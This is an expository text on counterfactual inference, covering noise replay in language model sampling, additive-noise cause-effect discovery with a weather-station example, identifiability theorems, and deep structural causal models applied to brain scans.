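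One sampler draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and always lists "sea" first. It writes "sea" if U is below 0.6 under the original prompt and below 0.4 under the new one. The original word was "sea", so U was below 0.6, and the replay gives "storm" with probability 1/3. The Gumbel-max mechanism from the previous section gives the same answer when there are only two tokens. Another sampler lists the more probable word first. Any U below 0.6 then produces "sea" under the original prompt and "storm" under the new one, so the replay is certain to give "storm". By the formulas of Lally and colleagues, 1/3 and 1 are also the sharp bounds on the probability that the replay gives "storm".

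If the program saved its random numbers, rerunning the code with them gives the counterfactual text exactly. With U = 0.2, the first sampler would have produced "sea" again and the second would have produced "storm". If only the text was saved, we have to assume a sampler and infer the noise, so the answer depends on which sampler we assume.

### Replaying recorded noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the noise. They gave two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, a Gumbel-max sampler, and proceed as follows:

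1. While the model generates the original text, store the state of the random number generator at every position. This takes about 16 integers per token, far less than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Change a word in the text, and keep everything before it.
3. Run the network on the changed text to get new probabilities for the next token.
4. Recreate the noise for that position from the stored state, add it to the log probabilities, and take the token with the largest total.
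5. Append this token and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the text ends.

Restarting the model from the changed word with the original random seed would not work, because the first new token would get the noise originally used for the first token of the answer.

In one example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds the legendary Golden Isle and loses everything. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the noise recorded from the original, it matched for two sentences, up to the sighting of the island, but then ended happily, with Maeve getting her lost love back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words, leaving the captain lost at sea instead of "haunted by the what-ifs".

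Changing the name slightly changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Once one token differs, the network generates the rest from a different text. The noise is also tied to token positions, so if the new story gets one token ahead of the old one, every later token gets noise that originally went with a different word.

In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 questions from real chats and replaced one random token in the first half of each answer, and separately one in the second half. They measured how many character or word edits separated the regenerated part from the original, relative to its length. Text regenerated with the same noise was closer to the original than text regenerated with fresh noise, for both models and across a range of settings. The similarity also depended on the sampler, since one that lists tokens in a fixed order kept the text closer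 than fresh noise did, but not as close as Gumbel-max.

### Invented people and bias

Chatzi and colleagues also used the replay to look for bias. They asked each model three times for census data on 50 fictional people. This gave 114 usable people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. The attributes came in a fixed order, with sex and race before occupation, income and education. They then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated what followed. To isolate the direct effect of sex on income, they held every other attribute before income fixed.

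In Llama's data, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. This was not visible in the original lists because the median income was the same for both sexes. In Ministral's data, Asian Americans would have had less education if they had been of another race, while Native Americans and Native Hawaiians would have had more. Asian Americans would also have moved from scientific and technical jobs towards the humanities if they had been Black.

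Regenerating many times with fresh noise would give the same average effects, since these do not depend on the sampler. Reusing the same noise reduces the variance of the comparison, which helps because there are only 114 people. It also supports a claim about each fictional person, but only for a model with this particular sampler.

### Inferring noise from a finished text

In *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start with a text but no record of the noise used to generate it, and ask how the text would have read if an edited network had produced it. They assume a Gumbel-max sampler. At each position, they run the original network on the preceding text and infer the noise as in the blood pressure example, except that the possible outcomes are the whole vocabulary instead of three levels. They then run the edited network with the inferred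 noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so one text has many possible counterfactuals.

Researchers often alter a model's internal representations to change one feature of its output, such as the gender of the person it describes. They can then regenerate the text with the same random noise to see what else the edit changed. Ravfogel and colleagues applied a gender edit to GPT2-XL, an older open model, and had it continue short biographies. The edit often changed the person's profession too.

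Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, regenerated 250 biographies with the same random noise and used a classifier to identify the professions. The most probable profession changed in 40% of cases. In one of them, the original biography describes a reporter from New Jersey who founded a news website. In the regenerated version, the same opening leads to "Boston College and USC before earning a law degree", and the classifier labels her an attorney.

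Replaying the noise through the unedited network would return the original text exactly, so the edit caused all of these changes. But the 40% does not measure gender bias, because the model received only the first eight tokens of each biography, and one different word early on can change much of what follows. Evidence of bias would be a consistent shift, for example from surgeons to nurses, and one could measure that with fresh noise as well.

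### Noise for text that no model wrote

The assumption is harder to defend when a person wrote the text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) aims to show students an improved version of their own work. It infers the noise under which a language model would have written a student's text, then reuses that noise with a prompt that asks for a higher score. Students do not write by sampling from a language model, and the paper says that its results are counterfactuals under a stand-in model and do not describe how students really write.

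The replay is not a strict counterfactual even for the stand-in model. McNichols and colleagues multiply the noise by a factor β, which they set to 0.1 for one collection of student writing and 0.05 for another. Choosing the largest "score + 0.1 × noise" is the same as choosing the largest "10 × score + noise", so the model is far less random in the replay than it was when they inferred the noise. Replaying the noise with the original prompt might therefore not reproduce the student's own text. Their shortcut for inferring the noise also draws it from a slightly different distribution than exact abduction would.

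Reusing the same noise keeps a rewrite close to the original, but it has a drawback. The table shows results for a version of Llama that McNichols and colleagues trained on student writing. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is based on character edits. Agreement measures how well an automated grader's scores match the scores specified in the prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| | Similarity | Agreement |
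|---|---|---|
| Summaries, fresh noise | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Summaries, inferred noise | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Essays, fresh noise | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Essays, inferred noise | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Four teachers compared the rewritten summaries with those of a model simply told to make minimal edits. In about half of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in similarity to the student's text. In the rest, they judged the noise-based version more similar 62% of the time, but they did not find it more useful overall.

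### Just running the model again

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that we don't need to reuse the original random noise to say what a model might have written under a different prompt. If you asked a model for its favourite colour and want to know what it would have said about food, you can ask it about food. This applies Beckers's earlier view that a truly random outcome carries no information about the outcome of an action not taken. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt makes every draw a new one.

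Real samplers use deterministic code to imitate randomness, but Beckers thinks these details are irrelevant. If a program seeds its random numbers with the time, what it would have written depends on whether we also imagine that it ran on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. He also objects that replacing a model's sampler with Gumbel-max, as Chatzi and colleagues do, assumes that the result is still the same model.

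Someone who wants to explain an answer may look for a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer. A sampler that favours the original tokens makes such changes harder to find. For example, if a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability under both prompts, running it again with new noise returns the same number once in 1,000 times on average, while any method that satisfies counterfactual stability always returns it.

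Beckers gets stability without choosing a sampler by excluding the outcomes that would violate it and drawing from the rest in proportion to their ordinary probabilities.

| Probability of "storm" under the new prompt | Original said "sea" | Original said "storm" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, fixed order or Gumbel-max | 0.33 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Replay, more probable word first | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
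| Run again | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Run again, stable outcomes only | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

The model writes "storm" 60% of the time under the new prompt. The first three methods match this rate on average, but the last one does not, so it is unsuitable for estimating how often a change of prompt leads to some outcome. This is a serious drawback in an audit.

Running the model again with new noise seems right for most questions about how a model responds to prompts, and it works for commercial models whose samplers nobody outside the company can see. Shared noise is still useful for comparing models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) runs different models on the same noise, so that chance affects them similarly and fewer samples are enough to compare their average scores. Win rates require more care, because how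 often one model's answer beats another's can depend on how the noise pairs the answers, no matter how many samples are taken.

### Keeping the meaning instead of the tokens

Pona and colleagues accept that something should carry over from the original text, but think it should be the meaning. They imagine a model playing a text adventure in which it meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, even though its original choice was cautious. If the jungle scene has more options than the bear scene, there is no noise to reuse for the extra ones.

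Their method adds a variable for the meaning of an action, here "cautious" or "courageous", and works in three steps:

1. Classify the original action, and infer the noise behind its meaning.
2. Use this noise to compute how probable each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Sample actions from the model in the new situation, and give more weight to those that fit the probable meanings.

This may require many samples from the model, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. An expert can define the meanings, or another language model can propose them.

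With the gender edit, the method changed the most probable profession in 4% of biographies, compared with 40% for the token-level replay. Pona and colleagues also changed the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and tracked the emotion of the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32% for the token-level replay. The gap was smaller when a language model found the categories itself, at 27% versus 54%.

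These figures show that the method keeps what it was designed to keep, but they do not make it a better test of the gender edit, because holding the profession fixed hides the edit's effect on it. Token-level noise also carries over more meaning than the bear example suggests. In *Waste Not, Want Not*, De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) reused Gumbel noise across different prompts and found that the answers became more alike in meaning and style.

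Choosing meanings over tokens also doesn't solve the original problem. The formulas of Pona and colleagues carry over the randomness in how an action gets its meaning. Hiding from a bear is always cautious, so there is no such randomness, and the formulas taken literally give the same answer as running the model again. To carry caution over to the lion, one has to treat caution itself as the result of a random draw and assume a mechanism for it. No program made that draw, so there is no recorded noise to check the answer against.

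## Altitude and temperature, and learning the equation from data

Anyone who runs a language model can save the random numbers used to generate its text. Outside computing, researchers usually have no record of the exogenous values and don't know the equation either. But if they assume a restricted form for how the exogenous variable enters the equation, they can often learn the equation from data and then work out each unit's exogenous value.

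*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) describes the standard example, which uses the altitudes and temperatures of 349 German weather stations. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) ask whether a program given only these two columns of numbers can tell which variable causes the other. They assume that one variable does cause the other, and that there is no confounding, feedback or biased selection of stations. The example is a good test because everybody knows that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

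### Why an unrestricted equation fits in both directions

If f can be any function, we can always write temperature = f(altitude, U) with U independent of altitude. Let U be a station's temperature rank among stations at the same altitude, from 0 for the coldest to 1 for the warmest. The ranks are uniformly distributed at every altitude, so U is independent of altitude, and a station's altitude and rank together determine its temperature.

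The same construction works in reverse. If we rank stations by altitude among those with the same temperature, altitude becomes a function of temperature and an independent U. Both models produce exactly the same data, but they predict different effects of interventions. In the reversed model, heating a station would change its altitude.

### Additive noise

The additive noise model breaks this tie by requiring that

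effect = f(cause) + noise,

with the noise independent of the cause. For the stations, a made-up but roughly realistic version is

temperature = 10 − 6 × altitude in km + noise.

Under this model, the distribution of temperatures has the same shape at every altitude and only moves up or down. The distribution of altitudes at a given temperature usually changes shape as well. Suppose altitudes are uniform between 0 and 2 km, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 degree. Stations at 4 degrees then lie between 833 and 1,167 metres, while stations at 10 degrees lie between 0 and 167 metres, because no station is below sea level. Errors in predicting altitude from temperature are therefore larger at 4 degrees than at 10. Because the errors depend on temperature, no additive noise model fits from temperature to altitude.

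Hoyer and colleagues, who proposed this method, proved that additive noise nearly always fits in only one direction. The best-known exception is a straight line with normally distributed altitudes and noise. If altitude has a mean of 1 km and a standard deviation of 0.5 km, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, then

altitude = 1.6 − 0.15 × temperature + noise

fits just as well, and its noise is independent of temperature. On this model, heating a station by one degree would lower it by 150 metres, but no amount of data on the two variables could rule that out.

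Even when an additive-noise model fits in only one direction, that direction could be wrong. Temperature could cause altitude through a complicated equation, yet the data could fit an additive-noise model only from altitude to temperature. Mooij and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would require a special combination of equation and distribution, but they call the principle an empirical assumption that they cannot make rigorous.

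### The test on residuals

To apply the idea to data, a program does the following:

1. Fit a curve that predicts temperature from altitude, and subtract the predictions from the actual temperatures. The differences are called residuals.
2. Do the same with the two variables exchanged.
3. In each case, measure how strongly the residuals depend on the variable used for prediction. The measure must detect any kind of dependence, such as a change in spread, and not just correlation.
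4. Choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

The program compares the two directions because it is hard to set a threshold for how much dependence should rule one out. The fitted curve is never exactly right, and its errors can make the residuals depend on altitude even if the true noise does not. Mooij and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a version of this procedure finds the correct direction if an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction. If the model holds in neither direction, the program will still choose one.

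### Other ways for noise to enter

The linear non-Gaussian model requires a straight line and excludes the combination of normal distributions that caused the problem above. The example with uniform altitudes and noise fits this model. The post-nonlinear model, effect = h(f(cause) + noise), allows an invertible distortion h after the noise is added, such as that of a thermometer with an uneven scale. In a location-scale model, the size of the noise may depend on the cause, so temperatures could vary more from station to station in the mountains than on the plains.

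Choosing the wrong restriction can be worse than guessing. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports results on simulated pairs of variables for RESIT, a version of the residual test that assumes additive noise.

| How the noise enters | Correct directions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Added | 100 |
| Location-scale | 60 |
| Location-scale, with S-shaped curves | 3 |
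| Multiplied | 5 |

In the last two rows, the residuals evidently look more independent in the wrong direction, so the program is consistently wrong.

### How often these methods find the right direction

Mooij and colleagues collected 100 real pairs of variables, now called the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, from fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. The original additive noise method chose the right direction for 63% of them, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. In calculating this accuracy, they gave less weight to pairs from the same dataset, which left the equivalent of only 37 independent pairs. Having compared 37 methods, they estimated that they would need about 120 independent pairs to show that a method with 65% accuracy was better than chance.

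Progress since then is hard to measure. *One Ruler* (2026) points out that published studies use between 95 and 108 of the pairs, weight them differently, and sometimes let a method skip the hard ones. For example, a method called SLOPE has a published accuracy of 82.4%, but only 77.2% when it has to decide every pair. Many studies also choose their settings after seeing the results. Even the newest studies differ in which pairs they include. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) drops pairs with a yes-or-no variable and keeps 99.

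*FoundCause* (2026) compares current methods on 102 pairs. A method called SLOPPY has the best weighted accuracy, 69.8%. FoundCause itself, a network trained in advance to recognise causal structure, gets 68.4%, although it has the most correct answers before weighting (76.5%). A standard program for the linear non-Gaussian model is at chance level. The best weighted results are between about 70% and 77%, so the best methods do better than chance but still get roughly a quarter of the pairs wrong. Some of these errors may be in the answer key, because nobody established the true directions by intervention, as *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) notes.

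### From the equation to a counterfactual

For the weather stations, we can rely on physics for the direction and use the data only to learn the curve. With the equation above, a station at 1 km has an expected temperature of 4 degrees. Suppose one such station has 5 degrees. Its noise is therefore 1, and at 2 km it would have had

10 − 6 × 2 + 1 = −1 degree.

The data supplied the 10 and the 6. The assumption of additive noise supplied the rest, as a small change to the equation shows. Suppose the noise has a symmetric distribution around zero, and its sign flips above 1.5 km:

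- up to 1.5 km: temperature = 10 − 6 × altitude + noise
- above 1.5 km: temperature = 10 − 6 × altitude − noise.

Perhaps the noise represents how sheltered a station is, and shelter warms low stations but cools high ones. The station at 1 km still has a noise of 1, but at 2 km its temperature would have been −2 − 1 = −3 degrees.

Since the noise is symmetric, subtracting it gives the same distribution of temperatures as adding it. The two models therefore predict the same data, and would do so even if someone placed the stations at random altitudes. The residuals are independent of altitude in both. The residual test can show that additive noise is wrong, but passing it does not make −1 the right answer. (This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem.)

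Skewed noise wouldn't solve the problem. The change of sign would then show up in the data, but we could reverse the ranks instead, so that a station warmer than 84% of its neighbours at 1 km would be warmer than only 16% of them at 2 km. This leaves the distribution at each altitude unchanged, whatever its shape.

### Units that keep their rank

Additive noise rules out such reversals, but a much weaker restriction is enough. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study equations that are invertible in their noise, so that the cause and the effect together determine the noise exactly. They prove that the data identify every unit's counterfactual outcome under two conditions:

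- The noise is independent of the cause.
- More noise always raises the effect, or always lowers it.

The theorem as printed could be read as allowing the effect to rise with the noise at some values of the cause and fall at others. The flipped model does this, so the direction must be the same at every value of the cause, as the proof assumes.

The proof follows the unit's rank. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A station with 5 degrees at 1 km is then warmer than 84% of stations at that altitude. Since temperature rises with the noise, the station's noise must be higher than 84% of all noise values. The noise has the same distribution at every altitude, so at 2 km the station would again be warmer than 84% of the others. We can look up that temperature in the data for 2 km, and it is −1 degree. If F(x, y) is the share of stations at altitude x with a temperature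 of at most y, the counterfactual temperature at altitude x′ is

F⁻¹(x′, F(x, y)).

This formula contains neither f nor the noise, and it also works if the noise is not additive. For example, if temperatures varied twice as much at 2 km as at 1 km, the station would have had 0 degrees at 2 km, which is one standard deviation (2 degrees at that altitude) above the average of −2. Additive, location-scale and post-nonlinear noise are all special cases, provided that the distortion h keeps the same form for every value of the cause.

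Invertibility alone is not enough to determine counterfactuals. In an example by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, the cause X is a fair coin flip, U is uniform between 0 and 1, and the effect is U when X = 1. When X = 0, the effect is U − 1 in one model and −U in the other. In both models, the effect is uniform between −1 and 0 when X = 0, and we can always recover U from X and the effect. But if we observe X = 0 and an effect of −0.3, the effect with X = 1 would have been 0.7 in the first model and 0.3 in the second.

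Rank preservation is a strong assumption about people. It implies that if one patient would do better than another when neither is treated, the same patient would also do better when both are treated. A trial cannot check this because we never observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

Sometimes there are good reasons to believe that ranks stay the same. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues consider a company that wants to know how recorded video sessions would have gone with a different algorithm for choosing picture quality. The download speed of each piece of video depends on the chosen quality and on the unobserved capacity of the network. More capacity means a faster download at any quality, so engineers can make this assumption without learning it from the data. In a test on simulated sessions, where the correct answers were known, the method's squared error was 4% of that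 of a standard simulator, which assumes that picture quality does not affect download speed.

### When the noise depends on the cause

That test used sessions in which the program chose the quality at random. Ordinarily, network conditions are a confounder because they affect both the choice of quality and the download speed. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also prove two results for this case.

One approach uses an instrument, like random assignment in the cholesterol trial. It requires the equation to be smooth as well as monotone in its noise, which lets the instrument identify each unit's counterfactual rather than only an interval for the average effect, as in the trial. The instrument must also have at least as many values as the cause and strongly influence the cause, whatever the unit's noise. When ten quality-choosing algorithms were assigned at random, the error was 10% of the standard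 simulator's.

The other result uses a measured variable that accounts for all the dependence between noise and cause. Suppose most high stations are in the south, where it is warmer at any given altitude, and the noise averages +1 degree in the south and −1 in the north. If the sign of the noise flipped above 1.5 km, high stations in the south would be colder than high stations in the north. Data that include latitude could therefore reveal the flip.

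But measuring latitude helps only under the assumption that it acts through the same noise term as everything else. Suppose instead that latitude enters the equation separately, and only the remaining noise changes sign. If that noise is symmetric at every latitude, the data look the same with or without the flip.

This approach can also handle effects with several dimensions, where it is unclear what "monotone" should mean. In one experiment, each unit is a hidden ellipse, and the data show one point on it at a known angle. The task is to draw the rest of the ellipse. The average error was 1% when the model used a third variable that influenced both the angle and the shape. When Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues shuffled the angles to remove the confounding and trained a model without that variable, the error was about 600%. Confounding usually makes inference harder, but here the variable that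 caused it provided information the method needed.

### Models that differ only in their labels

A learned equation does not have to recover the noise itself. One researcher might represent the noise as how much warmer a station is than expected, another as how much colder, and a third as the station's rank from 0 to 1. Their equations differ, but all three give the station a counterfactual temperature of −1 degree at 2 km.

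Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, turn this into a general definition. Two models with the same order of causes and effects are exogenously isomorphic if one can translate each exogenous variable of the first model into the corresponding variable of the second by a one-to-one function h, such that

- h turns the first model's distribution of exogenous values into the second's, and
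- f₂(x, h(u)) = f₁(x, u) for every value x of the direct causes and almost every u.

For two models to be isomorphic, the function h must not depend on x. Translating between the original temperature equation and the flipped one requires h(u) = u at low altitudes and h(u) = −u at high altitudes. Because h changes with altitude, these models are not isomorphic.

Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual, including those that combine several hypothetical changes. Matching exogenous values are equally probable in the two models and produce the same result in every equation under any intervention. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had shown the converse for single invertible equations, where two equations that agree on all counterfactuals can differ only in how they label the exogenous values.

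So the scale and distribution of the noise can remain unknown, as long as we know which outcome at one value of the cause corresponds to which outcome at another. Chen and Du call this rule the counterfactual transport. They show that fixing it, together with the order of the variables and the observed distribution, identifies all counterfactuals of an invertible model. For the stations, however, fixing the rule means stating that 5 degrees at 1 km corresponds to −1 degree at 2 km, which comes close to assuming the answer. Chen and Du acknowledge that such a rule is hard to verify in practice.

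Their more practical result assumes monotonicity and no confounding, which together determine the rule. It also covers variables with several components, such as temperature and rainfall at one station. With the earlier components fixed, each component must either always rise or always fall as its own noise increases, but the direction can differ between components. The order of the components is another assumption, because listing rainfall before temperature can give a different answer.

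### Noise that can change direction

Some physical systems behave like the flipped model. When a robot pushes an object, a small error in its position may turn the object left or right depending on where they touch. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, therefore drop the requirement that the noise always work in the same direction. They instead require that the translation between any two models with the same data not depend on the causes.

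They prove that, for invertible models with the same data, this condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. This explains why the condition is enough, but it also means that the condition restates what one needs to know. No model with continuous noise and a varying cause literally satisfies it, because one can always reverse the ranks for some values of the cause without changing the data. The condition makes sense only as a decision about which models to consider.

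The paper's program learns where the noise changes direction. On simulated data with an abrupt change, its average squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a method that assumes monotonicity, and it got the direction right about 98% of the time. The paper's counterexample, which has the same structure as the flipped temperature equation, shows that data alone cannot determine that direction in general. The program's success must therefore depend on restrictions that suit these simulations. In a simulated task where a robot opens a door, it correctly predicted every counterfactual success or failure in the main test. In a pushing task, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

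### Data from several environments

Researchers often have data from several places or periods in which the mechanism is the same but the circumstances differ. Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that three such datasets can be enough to identify the causal diagram, the equations up to relabelling, and the counterfactuals. They assume no confounding or feedback, smooth and invertible equations, and that the distribution of every exogenous variable differs enough between the datasets.

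Suppose stations in three countries obey the same temperature equation but have different distributions of altitudes and noise. At each combination of altitude and temperature, one calculates how quickly the logarithm of the density of stations changes as temperature rises. This rate depends on both the equation and the country's noise. Subtracting one country's rate from another's removes part of the equation's contribution, and dividing two such differences removes the rest. The result depends only on the temperature noise, so it is independent of altitude. The same calculation for altitude generally gives a result that depends on temperature, and this difference reveals the causal direction.

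This method replaces the residual test without assuming additive noise, and it works even for linear equations with normally distributed noise. In simulations with 3 variables, Montagna and Locatello's program ordered the variables with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 variables the error was about 0.3, while methods that used a single dataset did no better than a random order. There are no results on real data yet, and they present the program mainly as a check on the theory.

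Having several datasets also makes more of the assumptions testable. If no single equation fits all three countries, the mechanism is not the same everywhere. Montagna and Locatello show how data can reveal that some exogenous variable has the same distribution in every dataset, which would violate their assumptions.

Rank preservation is still an assumption, though here it comes from assuming that the effect of the noise changes smoothly with altitude. If that effect changed sign, it would have to pass through zero at some altitude, where all stations would have the same temperature and the equation would not be invertible. This argument doesn't rule out an abrupt change of sign. If the noise is symmetric around zero in each country, an equation with such a flip fits all three datasets as well as the original does.

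### Predictors trained on simulated models

A program can also skip the separate steps of finding the diagram and fitting the equations. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates many random models with additive noise and trains a neural network on them. The network receives a dataset, one unit's record and a hypothetical change, and predicts the probability of each possible outcome for that unit. The simulations provide the correct answer because they use the same noise in the actual and the hypothetical case.

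With additive noise, each diagram that fits the data implies one answer for each unit. If several diagrams fit, the network should divide its probability among their answers. For example, both directions fit when the stations' altitudes and the noise are normally distributed. If altitude causes temperature, the temperature at the station would have been −1 degree at 2 km. If temperature causes altitude, it would have stayed at 5 degrees after the move. Data from more stations would not show which direction is right, so the correct prediction gives each answer some probability. The split depends on how often the two kinds of model appear in the training simulations.

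Of the eight methods, CAFE had the lowest average error on six of the seven simulated benchmark datasets. The margin was often large, but on one of those six its error was 1.20, compared with 1.37 for predicting that nothing would change.

CAFE's uncertainty covers only the possibilities in its training data. If the dataset makes it clear that altitude causes temperature, a perfectly trained network would predict −1 degree with certainty. It would do the same if the noise really changed sign at 1.5 km, because the dataset would look the same and no model in its training data behaved that way.

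## Brain scans, and neural networks as structural equations

A station's temperature is a single number, so its rank among similar stations is enough to work out the counterfactual, as long as ranks stay the same. A brain scan has thousands of numbers, and there is no obvious way to rank people by all of them at once. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) still use structural equations to estimate how one person's scan would look at a different age or with a different brain volume. Their deep structural causal models use neural networks in place of the unknown equations.

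Their diagram has five variables: age, sex, brain volume, the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain) and the scan. Arrows run from age and sex to brain volume, from age and brain volume to ventricle volume, and from both volumes to the scan. Each variable has its own independent exogenous variable, so the model assumes no confounding. The researchers supply the diagram, and the networks learn only the equations.

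### From equations to networks

For age and the two volumes, Pawlowski and colleagues use normalising flows, which are chains of invertible functions that turn normally distributed noise into the variable. For brain volume, the chain amounts to

log(brain volume) = m(sex, age) + s(sex, age) × U,

where a small neural network computes m and s. This is a location-scale model on a logarithmic scale, so the data determine the counterfactual volume if the model's assumptions hold. Because the function is invertible, a program can calculate exactly how probable the model makes each observed volume, and training adjusts m and s to make the data as probable as possible.

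An invertible network for the scan would need a lot of computation, since even a shrunken scan has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. Pawlowski and colleagues instead use a decoder, a network that takes 100 noise values and the scan's causes and outputs an expected brightness for every pixel. Each pixel's actual brightness is this expected value plus a small leftover, so the scan's exogenous variable has two parts, the 100 noise values and the leftovers. A second network, the encoder, estimates the noise values from a scan and its causes. The exact probability of a scan is impractical to compute in this design, so training raises a lower limit on it.

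Suppose a woman of 50 has a brain volume of 1,188 ml, and the network gives m = 7.00 for her age, m = 6.95 for a woman of 70, and s = 0.08 for both. (These numbers are made up.) To find her scan at 70:

1. Infer the noise. The logarithm of 1,188 is 7.08, so U is 1. The noise for ventricle volume follows in the same way. The encoder gives probable values for the 100 numbers, and subtracting the decoder's output from the scan gives the leftovers.
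2. Set her age to 70.
3. Recompute. Her brain volume would be exp(6.95 + 0.08), or about 1,130 ml. This volume, her new age and the old noise give a new ventricle volume. The decoder then produces a scan from the new causes and the old 100 values, and the program adds the old leftovers.

The result is the original scan plus the difference between two decoder outputs, one for the new causes and one for the old. Details too fine for the decoder, such as the exact pattern of folds, therefore carry over from the original scan.

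### Digits and brains

Pawlowski and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes made a digit brighter. They knew the true equations, so they could compute the correct counterfactual image for strokes that were 2 units thicker. The table compares three models. The error is the average per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the fit is a lower bound on the log probability of the data, where higher is better.

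| Model | Counterfactual error | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full diagram | 17.6 | −5,693 |
| No arrow from thickness to brightness | 31.8 | −5,527 |
| Image unrelated to thickness and brightness | 41.6 | −5,925 |

The third model leaves the digit unchanged, and the second makes it thicker but not brighter. Yet the second model has the best fit. The fit scores are only lower limits, so the comparison is rough, but someone who chose a model by fit would have picked the wrong diagram.

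The brain model was trained on 70% of 13,750 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. There were no correct counterfactual scans to compare its output with, so the paper shows examples. In these, raising a person's age enlarges the ventricles slightly and shrinks the brain, while the folds stay recognisably the same.

Directly reducing brain volume has the opposite effect, making the ventricles smaller. This is probably a causal error. People with large heads tend to have both large brains and large ventricles, so head size, which is not in the diagram, may confound the two volumes. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes the reverse, that ventricles expand when the brain shrinks because both share the space inside the skull. This seems more plausible for a person whose skull stays the same size.

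### Why a perfect fit is not enough

The counterfactual scan can be wrong even with the right diagram, no confounding and unlimited data. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows this by rotating the exogenous noise.

Take just two features of a scan, the sizes of the left and right ventricles, measured in standard deviations from the average at age 50. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed at every age, and both averages are 1 unit higher at 70. One model that fits is

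- at 50: (left, right) = (U₁, U₂)
- at 70: (left, right) = (U₁ + 1, U₂ + 1).

A person with a large left ventricle, at (2, 0), would have had (3, 1) at 70. The second model is the same at 50, but at 70 it first rotates the noise by a quarter turn, so that (U₁, U₂) becomes (−U₂, U₁). The same person's noise of (2, 0) becomes (0, 2), and their ventricles at 70 would have been (1, 3), with the right one large instead of the left.

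Two independent normal variables with the same spread form a round cloud, and rotating it leaves it unchanged. Both models therefore produce the same distribution of scans at each age, and no experiment that set people's ages could distinguish them. Both are also invertible, but they are not isomorphic in Chen and Du's terms, because the translation between their noise values changes with age.

Requiring the equation to be smooth and invertible prevents the ranks from reversing when there is one noise variable, but it does not prevent a rotation when there are two. For example, if the noise rotated by 4.5 degrees a year between ages 50 and 70, the equation would be smooth in age and invertible throughout, but the ventricles would still change sides.

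The decoder for the brain scans takes 100 normally distributed noise values, which allows a vast number of such rotations. Training may well favour the simpler versions, but a good fit does not guarantee that the result is one of them. Pawlowski and colleagues warn that with such flexible networks "counterfactuals may not be uniquely defined".

### Searching for a rival model

Proving that a given set of assumptions rules out every rival is laborious, and a user may tolerate a small error. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore suggest estimating how large the error could be:

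1. Train a model on the data as usual.
2. Train a second model to fit the data equally well while disagreeing as much as possible with the first model's counterfactuals.
3. See how far apart the two can get before the second model's fit deteriorates.

They first tried this on Pawlowski and colleagues' equation for the brightness of a digit, which has one noise variable. The second model's fit worsened as soon as they pushed it to disagree with the first, as it should when the counterfactual is identified. They then made up an equation with a two-dimensional outcome and two noise variables. This time the second model kept a good fit until the squared disagreement was about as large as the average squared difference between the actual and the counterfactual outcome. The first model's answers could therefore be as far off as predicting that nothing would have changed.

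This estimate can be too low, because training may not find the rival that disagrees most. It also covers only rivals that the chosen type of network can represent. For example, if both networks assume additive noise, their agreement does not test that assumption.

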